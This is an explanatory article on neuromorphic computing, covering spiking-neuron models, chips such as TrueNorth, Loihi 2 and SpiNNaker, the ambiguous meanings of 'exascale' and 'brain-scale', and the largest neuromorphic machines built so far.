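# Exascale neuromorphic computing: brain-scale, low-power hardware and the speed of machine intelligence

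## What do "neuromorphic", "exascale" and "brain-scale" mean?

Neuromorphic computing is the design of computer hardware and algorithms modeled on nervous systems. A typical neuromorphic chip keeps memory next to the circuits that do arithmetic, sends brief pulses between artificial neurons, and does work only when a pulse arrives. The main attraction is energy efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the fastest supercomputers draw tens of megawatts. The goal of "exascale neuromorphic computing" is a machine that does about a billion billion (10^18) operations a second with roughly the power and size of a brain. Nobody has built one. How far off it is depends heavily on what counts as an operation and as brain-scale hardware, and people use both terms loosely.

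### Neurons, synapses and the brain's basic figures

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. When the combined effect of those signals crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike, as Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (2026). Spikes are all-or-nothing, but synapses differ in how strongly they respond to one, and this strength is called the synapse's weight. For example, suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1.0 and three synapses with weights 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3. If spikes arrive at all three, the total is 0.8 and the neuron does not fire. If spikes arrive at only the first two, the total is 1.1 and it fires. Learning consists largely of changes in the weights. An artificial network that works this way, with spikes spread out over time, is called a spiking neural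 network. Most commercial AI uses a simpler kind of network, in which each neuron passes on an ordinary number at every step.

Riaz gives the usual figures for the human brain of roughly 86 billion neurons and 20 watts. The number of synapses is much less certain. Estimates run from about 10^14 to 10^15, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Neurons are also slow. Carver Mead, the engineer who named the field, assumed in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) that a pulse reaches each synapse about ten times a second on average. Multiplying that rate by the synapse estimates gives 10^15 to 10^16 synaptic events a second for the whole brain. Both inputs are rough, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful, and whether synaptic events are the right measure of the brain's computing power is disputed.

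### Why moving data costs energy

Nearly all computers follow the von Neumann architecture, in which a processor does the arithmetic, a separate memory holds the program and the data, and wires connect the two. To add one weight to a running total, the processor fetches both from memory, adds them and sends the result back. Moving the data often takes more energy than the addition. Switching a wire from 0 to 1 means filling it with charge, and a longer wire holds more charge, so it takes more energy to switch. Mead estimated that digital chips in 1990 wasted a factor of about 100 in energy by charging wires rather than transistors.

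Computer scientists call this traffic the von Neumann bottleneck, a term that Riaz traces to John Backus in 1978. It takes time as well as energy, and supercomputer rankings show how much it slows machines down. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the June 2026 list, reached 2.198 x 10^18 operations a second on Linpack, the standard test. Linpack solves a large set of linear equations and reuses each number many times once the processor has fetched it. On HPCG, a test that fetches data more often, as many real applications do, the same machine reached 0.022 x 10^18, one hundredth of its Linpack speed.

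A brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, list this closeness of memory and computation as the first advantage of neuromorphic systems over ordinary AI chips, because less data has to travel. The second is the sparse use of spikes, since a neuron with nothing to send uses little energy. They concede that conventional engineers could achieve the same savings from the top down, and claim only that copying evolution's solutions is quicker.

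### Where the word "neuromorphic" came from

Mead, who worked at the California Institute of Technology, coined the term in 1989 according to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), or in 1990 according to *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017). He set out the argument at length in his 1990 paper. He calculated that a digital operation used about a million times the energy needed to switch one transistor. The wires accounted for a factor of 100. The other factor of 10,000 arose because a digital chip reduced each transistor's behaviour to a 1 or a 0 and then switched about 10,000 transistors to do one operation.

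His remedy was to use the physics of the circuit to compute. At low voltages the current through a transistor rises exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does. Currents that flow into the same point add together, so addition needs no separate circuit. Mead's student Misha Mahowald used these effects in a silicon retina. Each light sensor connected to a grid of resistors, and each point of the grid connected to its six neighbours. The voltage at each point settled, without a processor, to an average of the brightness nearby, with closer sensors counting for more. The chip output the difference between each sensor's reading and that local average, which brings out edges.

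Mead also predicted that digital chips would improve by about another factor of 100, to around a billionth of a joule per operation, and then hit fundamental limits. At that point, he wrote, a digital system would still need 10 megawatts to match one brain. But on TOP500's figures, El Capitan, an American supercomputer, now does 60.94 billion 64-bit operations a second for each watt, or about 1.6 x 10^-11 joules per operation. That is about a sixtieth of the energy Mead expected a single chip to need at the limit, and it covers a whole machine doing fairly demanding arithmetic. There is still a case for imitating neurons, but it can't depend on digital technology having stalled where he thought it would.

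In *Introducing ‘Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering’*, Indiveri (2021) describes how "neuromorphic" also came to cover digital chips that simulate spiking networks, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, and even SpiNNaker, a machine built from many conventional processor cores. Materials scientists adopted the word for memristors, devices whose electrical resistance stores a value and can stand in for a synapse. Others use it for algorithms alone. Indiveri writes that only a few academic groups still pursue the original analogue programme.

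Some engineers would say the word "neuromorphic" was never tied to analogue circuits. Teaching slides from the University of Washington's *Neuromorphic engineering* give an "original definition" that covers either the physical properties of nervous systems or their ways of representing information, and list analogue circuits among the things neuromorphic engineering is not. Kudithipudi and colleagues give an even broader current definition, a brain-inspired approach to hardware and algorithms that runs artificial neural networks efficiently. It requires neither analogue circuits nor spikes.

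The wider meaning of "neuromorphic" matters for energy. Mead noted that both digital and analogue designs could save energy by shortening wires, whereas the larger saving, a factor of 10,000, came from using device physics directly. A digital neuromorphic chip can make the first saving but forgoes much of the second, so evidence about one kind of "neuromorphic" hardware does not automatically apply to another.

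### Three things called exascale

"Exa" is the metric prefix for 10^18. In supercomputing, "exascale" strictly means 10^18 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits. The TOP500 list ranks machines by their Linpack score at this precision. Five machines on the November 2026 list exceed the threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. They range from LineShine, at 2.198 exaflops and 42.2 megawatts, to Germany's JUPITER Booster, at 1.0 exaflops and 15.8 megawatts.

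AI hardware follows a looser convention. Neural networks tolerate rough numbers, so AI chips work with 16, 8 or even 4 bits at a time, and a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. The circuits are smaller and the data lighter, and one chip can do far more operations a second. NVIDIA publishes ratings for a single rack of its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs):

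| Kind of arithmetic | Rated speed of one rack, in exaflops |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0024 |
| 32-bit | 0.0094 |
| 16-bit | 0.288 |
| 8-bit | 1.26 |
| 4-bit, for training | 2.52 |
| 4-bit, for running a trained network | 3.6 |

The last figure is also a "sparse" one, which assumes that some of the numbers are zeros the hardware can skip. One rack is equivalent to three exascale computers by the figure in the bottom row, but it would take more than 400 racks to make one exascale computer by the figure in the top row.

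Headlines tend to drop the qualifier. James's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a 40-rack installation with 1,152 of these GPUs. The 60 exaflops only make sense as 4-bit operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same GPUs have a rated peak of about 0.038 exaflops, which would put the installation between 50th and 100th place on the November TOP500. Conversely, LineShine leads that list, but Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* points out that it is not a world-leading machine for training AI.

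Neuromorphic engineers instead count synaptic operations. In each one, a spike passes through a synapse, and the chip reads the synapse's weight and adds it to the receiving neuron. When IBM presented its TrueNorth chip, project leader Modha (2014) claimed in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that it performed 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, and called it a "synaptic supercomputer". At that efficiency, 10^18 synaptic operations per second would take about 22 megawatts, well within the range of power that conventional exascale machines use.

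Synaptic operations can't be converted to floating-point operations at a fixed rate. Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, giving the network a million weights. A GPU that runs it densely does a million multiplications and a million additions per pass, regardless of how many neurons are active. If only 20 neurons spike, an event-driven chip does 20,000 synaptic operations. If the two results are equally good, each synaptic operation has replaced a hundred floating-point ones. But a spiking network may need many time steps to reach an answer that the GPU reaches in a single pass, and with a hundred such steps the chip would do as many operations as the GPU. The rate depends on the network, the task and the sparsity (the share of neurons that are inactive at a given moment). A claim that a neuromorphic machine is "exascale-equivalent" therefore means little unless its maker specifies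 the measure by which it matches an exascale computer.

If the brain handles 10^15 to 10^16 synaptic events a second, a machine that performs 10^18 synaptic operations a second would handle 100 to 1,000 times as many. Exascale in this sense would be far more than a real-time simulation of a brain requires, at least if one synaptic operation fairly represents what a synapse does.

Supercomputing planners had looked to neuromorphic methods well before any exascale machine existed. In 2010 Forsythe, Branch and McKenzie proposed a project at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, in *Toward exascale computing through neuromorphic approaches*. They observed that nervous systems outperform computers on little energy even though single neurons fire slowly, and asserted that the next major breakthrough in computing power would come from imitating them. The project itself aimed only to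 develop a concept for reaching exascale this way, with a team of specialists in supercomputing, microfabrication, nanotechnology and the cognitive and biological sciences.

All five machines now above the exascale threshold use conventional processors, four of them with GPUs or similar accelerators. In 2018 a European planning document, *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing*, still presented brain-inspired design as a way around the power limits of shrinking transistors, but the intended application was embedded AI, which runs inside small devices.

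### Brain-scale by neurons, by synapses, and by ability

"Brain-scale" is similarly loose, since it can refer to the number of neurons or the number of synapses. The TrueNorth chip has 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses, according to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014). Matching the brain's neuron count would take about 86,000 of these chips, while matching its synapse count would take between 390,000 and 3.9 million.

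Lecture slides from the University of Utah describe a projected 96-rack TrueNorth system as "human brain scale". It would have had 412 billion neurons, nearly five times as many as a human brain, and 10^14 synapses, which is at the bottom of the human range. Neuron counts are easier to find, but the synapse count is a better guide to how much hardware a machine needs, because every synapse takes up memory and every spike requires work at each synapse it reaches.

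Neither count measures ability. A network with 86 billion neurons wired like a human brain's would still do nothing useful if its weights were random. Kudithipudi and colleagues warn that ranking chips against animal brains by number of neurons, though intuitive, misses much of what is distinctive about the hardware. They prefer to judge scale by whether a whole system, including its software, has the size, speed and energy use that complex real-world tasks require. The AI systems in wide use today mostly run on GPUs and have no spiking neurons, so their abilities don't come from brain-scale hardware in either sense.

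### Two meanings of speed

The "speed of machine intelligence" can mean how fast a given system runs, measured by how many seconds it takes to answer a question or how much simulated time passes in its network per second of real time. Indiveri describes neuromorphic hardware that runs at different speeds. SpiNNaker is designed to run in biological real time, the pace of the nervous system it imitates, while wafer-sized circuits from the same European research programme run their neurons faster than that. The phrase can also mean how soon capable systems arrive, which depends on research, money and training methods as well as on chips. A new processor might run an existing AI system ten times faster without bringing a more capable one any closer. Cheaper hardware might let developers train a better system sooner, even if that system answered questions no faster than the old one.

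## How do neuromorphic chips work?

Most neuromorphic chips run some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a model that keeps one running total for each neuron. The neuron in the earlier example added up spikes that arrived together. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron also adds up spikes that arrive at different times, but its total shrinks between spikes, so a recent spike counts for more than an old one.

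### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The running total is the neuron's membrane potential, named after the voltage across a nerve cell's outer membrane. On a digital chip, time advances in steps, and at each step the chip computes:

u(t) = λ × u(t − 1) + Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(t)

Here u(t) is the potential at step t. The leak factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old potential carries over to the new step. The weight of synapse i is wᵢ, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if a spike arrives at that synapse during the step and 0 if not. Σ means the chip adds up the results for all the neuron's synapses. If u(t) reaches the neuron's threshold, the neuron fires and its potential returns to zero.

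Take the same neuron as before, with a threshold of 1.0 and weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3 at synapses A, B and C. Give it a leak factor of 0.8 and start it at zero:

| Step | Spikes arriving at | Left over from the last step | Added by spikes | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | none | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | B and C | 0.384 | 0.2 | 0.584 |
| 4 | A | 0.467 | 0.6 | 1.067: the neuron fires and resets to 0 |

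Whether the neuron fires depends on the gap between spikes as well as their number. Two spikes at A in consecutive steps would make this neuron fire, because 0.48 + 0.6 = 1.08. With one silent step between them, the potential would reach only 0.984 and the neuron would not fire. Without a leak, two spikes at A would be enough even if they came an hour apart. A network of leaky neurons can therefore carry information in the timing of its spikes.

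### One spike's route through a digital chip

A digital chip rarely has a separate circuit for every neuron. Transistors switch far faster than biological neurons fire, so one core, a small processing unit with its own memory, can simulate hundreds or thousands of neurons in turn. Yousefzadeh (2025), in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*, calls this time-multiplexing and concedes that it is biologically implausible, but it saves a great deal of chip area.

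Thousands of neurons on a chip also share the same wires, so each spike has to carry the number of the neuron that sent it. On a digital chip, a spike is therefore a small packet of data, in a format called address-event representation. In a brain, a spike needs no such label because each nerve fibre leads only to its own targets.

Suppose neuron 17 on core 5 reaches its threshold. The core sends a packet with the neuron's address to a router. Routers sit at the crossings of an on-chip network, usually a grid, and forward the packet from one router to the next until it reaches, say, core 9. Core 9 uses the address to look up, in its local memory, which neurons receive input from neuron 17 and the weight for each. It adds each weight to that neuron's running total, then applies the neuron equation and sends a new packet for any neuron that has reached its threshold. *Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic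 Processor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026) describes the same process inside a core of Intel's Loihi 2, where a "synapse" block applies the weights and a "neuron" block then updates the neurons.

Designers have solved the addressing problem in different ways. In IBM's TrueNorth, according to Yousefzadeh, each neuron stores the 26-bit address of a single destination core, out of 64 million possible ones, so a neuron that needs to reach two cores must be duplicated. In SpiNNaker, a packet identifies only its source. Tables in the routers determine where it goes next, and a router copies it where the paths divide. This is more flexible, but the routing information takes up memory that could have held weights. In another chip, NeuronFlow, it takes up about a quarter of the memory.

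### Which steps cost energy, and why silence is cheap

If neuron 17 has 500 targets on core 9, one spike requires the chip to move one packet, read 500 weights and do 500 additions, so most of the work is at the receiving end. Yousefzadeh found this on SENECA, a chip from the Belgian research centre imec. The processing cores were always the main bottleneck for both energy and speed, and the network contributed little. SENECA's cores were general-purpose processors at that stage, which spend energy fetching and decoding instructions, so the network's share would probably be larger on a chip whose cores avoid that overhead.

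Reading a weight takes little energy because the wires are short. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) states that memory and processor sit millimetres to centimetres apart in conventional designs. A Loihi 2 core, including its memory, covers 0.21 square millimetres, so a weight is a fraction of a millimetre from the circuit that uses it.

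When a neuron doesn't fire, it sends no packet, so nothing downstream has to read or add a weight for it. According to Yousefzadeh, 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) bases the entire argument for neuromorphic efficiency on this sparsity.

Some chips save more energy by having no clock. A conventional chip has a clock signal that ticks billions of times a second and makes circuits switch even when they have no work to do. In an asynchronous chip, a circuit starts when its neighbour signals that data is ready. Other neuromorphic chips have clocked circuits but are still event-driven, because they process a spike only when one arrives.

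TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* describes an ideal in which neurons update only when they receive input. Real chips fall short of this because a silent neuron's potential still has to leak away, so the chip must either update the neuron at every step or calculate the missed decay later. Chips also usually store the weights in SRAM, a fast kind of memory that needs constant power to keep its contents. These overheads use power even when few neurons fire, so lower activity reduces total energy use but can raise the energy per operation. TrueNorth's efficiency figures seem to show this effect. Modha claimed 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, whereas Katti and colleagues give 400 billion, probably for a much busier network that spreads the fixed power over more operations.

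### TrueNorth

IBM developed TrueNorth under SyNAPSE, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA funded to build a computer resembling a mammal's brain. The chip has 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each, and every neuron can receive input through 256 synapses. IBM made it on a 28-nanometre process. The number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors. Katti and colleagues give the chip's area as 430 square millimetres and its power as 65 milliwatts.

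Most of TrueNorth's circuits have no clock, but a shared signal synchronizes the cores a thousand times a second and keeps the network running at roughly biological speed. Users can choose the connections and set each neuron's parameters, such as its threshold and leak, but they can't replace the neuron model. The chip doesn't learn, so developers train a network on ordinary computers and then load the weights. TrueNorth has reached the end of its life, according to Katti and colleagues.

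### Loihi and Loihi 2

Intel presented Loihi in 2017 and opened it to outside researchers in 2018. The chip has 128 asynchronous neuron cores, each with 1,024 neurons, and three conventional x86 processors, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). The x86 processors handle tasks such as converting incoming data into spikes. Loihi 2 followed in 2021, made on a pre-production version of the Intel 4 manufacturing process. Most of the Loihi figures below come from Intel Labs' *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*.

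| | TrueNorth | Loihi | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and year | IBM, 2014 | Intel, 2017 | Intel, 2021 |
| Process | 28 nm | Intel 14 nm | Intel 4 |
| Area | 430 mm² | 60 mm² | 31 mm² |
| Neuron cores | 4,096 | 128 | 128 |
| Neurons, at most | 1 million | 128,000 | 1 million |
| Synapses, at most | 256 million | 128 million | 120 million |
| What a spike carries | nothing but its address | nothing but its address | an integer of up to 32 bits |
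| Neuron model | fixed, with adjustable parameters | fixed, with adjustable parameters | a short program |
| Learning on the chip | none | programmable rules | programmable rules, with a separate teaching signal for each neuron |
| Power | 65 mW | about 100 mW in real-time work, over 1 W at full speed | about 2.3 W |

Loihi's power use depends on how fast events arrive. Mike Davies, who directs Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, gave the two figures in the table in *An Interview with Intel Lab's Mike Davies* (Cutress, 2021). The chip draws about 100 milliwatts when it follows events in the physical world, most of which are slow by the standards of electronics. It draws more than a watt on problems such as railway timetabling, where users want the answer as soon as possible. Davies expected Loihi 2 to use similar power, though it can use more at full speed. The 2.3 watts in the table, from Katti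 and colleagues, corresponds to 33.9 trillion operations a second.

According to Davies, the biggest change in Loihi 2 was that users could program the neurons. In the first Loihi, the neuron was a fixed circuit with adjustable settings. His team had expected the details of the neuron to matter little compared with how neurons worked together, but outside researchers kept getting better results from more complicated neurons. One kind that the first Loihi could not run oscillates like a pendulum after receiving a spike. Networks of such neurons could solve the same problems with fewer neurons and weights.

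On Loihi 2, each neuron model is a short program built from about a dozen kinds of instruction, including adding, multiplying, comparing, jumping to another line and sending a spike. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs only a few instructions. The core reads the old potential, multiplies it by the leak factor, adds the new input, compares the result with the threshold, sends a spike if necessary and stores the new potential. Davies said Loihi 2 still differs from an ordinary processor because its memory stays local and its cores work in parallel.

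Researchers have since used the chip for quite different tasks. *Robust PnP* uses it to calculate an object's position and orientation from a set of points in a camera image, a geometry problem that involves no learning. According to the paper, the method also doesn't really communicate by asynchronous spikes. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) is closer to the chip's original purpose. It uses neurons that inhibit one another until a few of them together represent the image.

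The maximum neuron and synapse counts can be misleading. Loihi 2 has eight times as many neurons as Loihi but only slightly more transistors (2.3 billion against 2.1 billion), mostly because each core can divide its memory flexibly between neurons and synapses. According to Intel Labs, each core has up to 128 kilobytes for synapses, or about 134 million bits for the whole chip, which is little more than one bit for each of 120 million synapses. With 8-bit weights, the chip could hold about 17 million synapses. If it also had its full million neurons, each would have about 16 synapses, compared with thousands for a neuron in the human brain.

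Compression helps when the connections follow a pattern. Networks that process images often apply the same small set of weights at every position, and Loihi 2 stores that set only once. Intel Labs reports a 17-fold increase in effective capacity for some of these networks. A network with irregular connections and a distinct weight for every synapse gains much less.

Both chips also lack the large external memory that conventional processors use, so a bigger network always needs more chips. According to Davies, the links between Loihi chips became a bottleneck in large systems, even though spikes were sparse. He said neuromorphic computing needs smaller transistors more than almost any other architecture, because its commercial viability depends on how much memory fits on a chip.

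### What number-carrying spikes changed

A plain spike conveys only its source and its timing. Spiking networks commonly encode a number as a firing rate, so 0.75 might be sent as 75 spikes in 100 time steps. That takes 75 packets, each of which causes weight reads at every target. The receiving neuron has to wait 100 steps for the full number, and twice as long for twice the precision.

On Loihi 2, a spike can carry an integer, and the receiving core multiplies each weight by it, so a single packet can replace the 75. According to Intel Labs, the integer typically has 8 bits and uses negligible extra energy.

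With these "graded" spikes, Loihi 2 can run what Intel calls sigma-delta neural networks. Their neurons compute the same values as those of an ordinary deep network, but send only significant changes. If a neuron ignores changes below 0.05 and its values over four steps are 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.80, it sends 0.50 at the first step, nothing at the second and third, and +0.30 at the fourth. In Intel's simulations of a nine-layer network, this method was more than ten times faster and more energy-efficient than the firing-rate method on the original Loihi. The saving depends on how much of the input changes. Most of the picture from a fixed camera stays the same from one frame to the next, so the neurons send little, but if everything changes at every step, they send nearly everything.

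Graded spikes make neuromorphic chips more like conventional AI hardware. Developers can carry over more of an ordinary trained network, and each synaptic operation now includes a multiplication as well as an addition, much like the operation a GPU performs for each weight. A synaptic operation on Loihi 2 may therefore involve more computation than one on TrueNorth, which makes the two chips' operation totals harder to compare.

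### Learning on the chip

Loihi and Loihi 2 can change their weights while a network is running. Each core does this using local information in the form of traces. A trace is a number that jumps when a neuron fires and then decays, so it shows how recently the neuron was active. One widely used rule in neuroscience strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, since the first spike may have helped cause the second, and weakens the synapse if the order was reversed.

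Such a rule takes no account of whether the result was useful. Adding a reward deals with that:

Δw = η × x × y × r

Here Δw is the change in the weight, η is the learning rate, x and y are the traces of the sending and receiving neurons, and r is the reward. With η = 0.1, x = 0.5, y = 0.8 and a reward of 1, the weight rises by 0.04. With a reward of 0 it stays the same, and with a reward of −1 it falls by 0.04. Users can program their own versions of these rules.

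The original Loihi broadcast a single reward signal, so every recently active synapse received credit or blame according to that signal, even if its own contribution had been unhelpful. Loihi 2 can send each receiving neuron a different third factor, such as that neuron's share of the error. This resembles backpropagation, which trains nearly all current AI systems by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Intel Labs describes approximations of backpropagation as one of the main uses of the new feature.

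Intel Labs describes small-scale learning, such as recognizing new smells or hand gestures. This could be valuable in a robot that has to adapt as it works, but it is far from training a large language model on a chip. Katti and colleagues report that most neuromorphic processors still run networks that developers trained elsewhere, usually on GPUs. They say spiking networks are hard to train, which is one of the main obstacles for chips like Loihi 2, and Yousefzadeh describes training these networks on GPUs as extremely slow.

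### SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS and NorthPole

SpiNNaker, which began at the University of Manchester, simulates neurons in software instead of using dedicated neuron circuits. Each chip of the first version contains 18 small ARM processors, similar to those in phones, that run programs to calculate the neuron equation. Researchers can change the neuron model or learning rule by rewriting the program. The drawback is that a general-purpose processor has to fetch and decode several instructions to do what a dedicated circuit does directly. SpiNNaker 2, made on a 22-nanometre process, has about 150 processors per chip and added circuits that speed up common operations. SpiNNcloud Systems sells it.

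BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, is closer to Mead's original idea. It represents a neuron's potential as a real voltage on a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Current from the synapses fills the capacitor while another current drains it, and the voltage follows

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I

where C is the capacitance, V the voltage, g the strength of the leak, E the resting voltage and I the total current from the synapses. This is the leaky integrate-and-fire equation in continuous time. No processor calculates it, because the circuit behaves that way physically, and faster than a biological neuron. Spikes still travel between neurons as digital signals.

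However, every analogue neuron needs its own circuit, since one capacitor can't hold several neurons' voltages in turn. BrainScaleS-2 has only 512 neurons in 32 square millimetres, although it uses an older 65-nanometre process. Circuits that should be identical also differ slightly, and their behaviour can drift. Engineers can transfer a digital design to a newer process fairly easily, but Yousefzadeh points out that an analogue one needs a complete redesign. He thinks digital chips may be more efficient overall for this reason, even though analogue circuits can run on extremely little power. In the comparison by Katti and colleagues, BrainScaleS-2 does 9.29 billion operations per second per watt and TrueNorth does 400 billion, though their operations are not of the same kind. Analogue circuits don't automatically achieve the factor of 10,000 that Mead hoped to gain from device physics.

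NorthPole, IBM's successor to TrueNorth, does not use spikes. IBM introduced it in 2023 to run ordinary trained networks, using 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers. Its 256 clocked cores do the same arithmetic whatever the input contains, so it gives up the energy TrueNorth saves when spikes are sparse. Like TrueNorth, it places memory next to the arithmetic. All the weights stay on the chip, which saves the energy of fetching them from outside while a network is running.

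### Flexibility against efficiency

A circuit built for one task needs little energy for control, but it can't do anything else. *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (IO+, 2026) describes how imec encountered this trade-off, drawing on a talk by Paul Detterer, an engineer there. imec modelled its first neuromorphic chips closely on spiking networks. They were very efficient but suited few applications. Its in-memory computing technology, which does arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights, was also efficient, but it was designed for one application and was hard to reuse. The engineers moved to placing the arithmetic beside the memory, which saves less energy but adapts better to new uses.

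imec's latest design mixes flexible parts, which can run different kinds of AI model, with hardwired parts for particular jobs. A second-generation chip had recently come back from the factory in July 2026 and engineers were measuring it, so it isn't yet clear how much efficiency they gave up. The company Innatera has made a similar compromise with Pulsar, a chip for small battery-powered devices. It combines spiking circuits, a conventional neural-network accelerator and an ordinary processor, according to Cox (2026), in *Innatera’s Pulsar Delivers Brain-Inspired Computing to Power-Constrained Edge AI Devices*.

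Yousefzadeh disputes that flexibility always reduces performance. Software can improve after a chip is made, and a flexible chip benefits more from those improvements. He points to several cases in which well-programmed ordinary processors beat specialized ones. On one small network, SENECA with only general-purpose cores used 34 microjoules and SpiNNaker 2 used 7.1, compared with 372 for the more specialized Loihi. One small network can't settle the question, but the result shows that hardwiring the neuron doesn't guarantee low energy use. Losing flexibility also matters more in AI than in most fields, because popular network designs can change during the years it takes to develop a chip.

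### Is there a Loihi 3?

Intel does not appear to have released a successor to Loihi 2. *The Brain-Like Revolution* (2026), from TokenRing's machine-written press feed, describes a January 2026 release of Loihi 3 with detailed specifications, but no Intel announcement or report from an established outlet seems to support it. In July 2026, Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still presented Loihi 2, the company's second-generation chip, and did not mention a third generation.

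Intel remains interested in neuromorphic computing. When it appointed Pushkar Ranade as chief technology officer in 2026, it listed the field among the "critical emerging areas" he would develop. In October, *Intel技術トップ、AI開発の減速論に「同意できない」* (Mynavi News, 2026) reported that he described asynchronous, brain-like chips as a way to cut power drastically, though he spoke of this as an aim and named no product. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has talked about spending the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture that might be neuromorphic.

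## How large are the neuromorphic machines built so far?

The largest neuromorphic machine by neuron count appears to be China's Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, which dates from August 2025. Zhejiang University, which built it, says it has 15 servers, each with 64 of the university's Darwin-III chips. Together they hold more than 2 billion neurons and typically draw 2,000 watts. The machine has over 100 billion synapses, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). It has a little over 2% as many neurons as the human brain, but only about 0.1% as many synapses, even using the lowest estimate of 10^14 for the brain.

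The previous record-holder was Hala Point, according to Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. Intel built it from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a chassis the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Sandia received the machine in early 2024. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point* gives twice the rack space and 138.2 billion synapses, which is the total for 1,152 chips with 120 million synapses each. Intel counts only 122 of the 128 cores on each chip, which would explain most of the difference in synapse counts. Intel's figures are safer to use because it built the machine.

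### Machines that run, and one that may not

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California bought a much smaller machine in 2016. It had 16 TrueNorth chips, 16 million neurons and 4 billion synapses, and drew 2.5 watts, according to R&D World's *Building a Brain-inspired Supercomputer* (2016). A single chip draws 70 milliwatts, according to the same article, so the 16 chips account for 1.1 watts. The rest presumably went to the supporting electronics, which chip specifications leave out.

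Intel's 2020 Pohoiki Springs system used the first Loihi chip. The Next Platform reports that it had over 100 million neurons. With every chip at full capacity, a machine of that size would need about 780 chips and have about 100 billion synapses. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* reports only 50 million neurons for the Pohoiki Springs system that Sandia received, perhaps because that system was smaller.

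The University of Manchester switched on a SpiNNaker machine with a million processors in 2018. With 18 processors per chip, it has about 56,000 chips. Oliver Rhodes, a researcher there, explains in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that the processors sleep until spikes arrive. SpiNNcloud Systems supplied a machine with the newer SpiNNaker 2 chips to Sandia in 2025, and Scientific Computing World's *SpiNNcloud delivers brain‑inspired supercomputer* reports another for the Neuromorphic Commons, a shared research facility known as THOR. All these machines simulate neurons in software. The number they can handle depends on how complicated the neuron program is and how fast it has to run, so a neuron total for SpiNNaker is not equivalent to one for Loihi.

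The machine most publicized for its size is DeepSouth, at Western Sydney University in Australia. The university's December 2023 announcement, *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built*, called it the first supercomputer able to simulate networks at the scale of the human brain. Data Center Dynamics' *Western Sydney University to get DeepSouth neuromorphic supercomputer in 2024* gave April 2024 as the date and noted that the university had disclosed little about the hardware. The Decoder's *DeepSouth supercomputer to simulate neural networks on a brain scale from 2024* reported that it was to use off-the-shelf FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs are quick to design for, but they take more area and power than a chip made for one purpose. The university's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* still presents DeepSouth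 as a project, and nobody seems to have reported that it runs, so it is classed here as announced rather than working.

| Machine | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth system, Livermore | 2016 | 16 million | 4 billion | 2.5 W | 16 chips | R&D World |
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | 2018 | depends on the program | depends on the program | — | 1 million processors | Scallan |
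| Pohoiki Springs | 2020 | 100 million | about 100 billion | — | about 780 chips | The Next Platform; synapses and chips calculated |
| Hala Point, Sandia | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2,600 W at most | 1,152 chips in a chassis the size of a microwave oven | Intel |
| SpiNNaker 2 machines, Sandia and THOR | from 2025 | depends on the program | depends on the program | — | — | Scientific Computing World (THOR) |
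| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang | 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | 2,000 W typically | 960 chips in 15 servers | Zhejiang University; insideHPC |
| DeepSouth, Western Sydney | announced 2023 | — | — | — | — | Western Sydney University |

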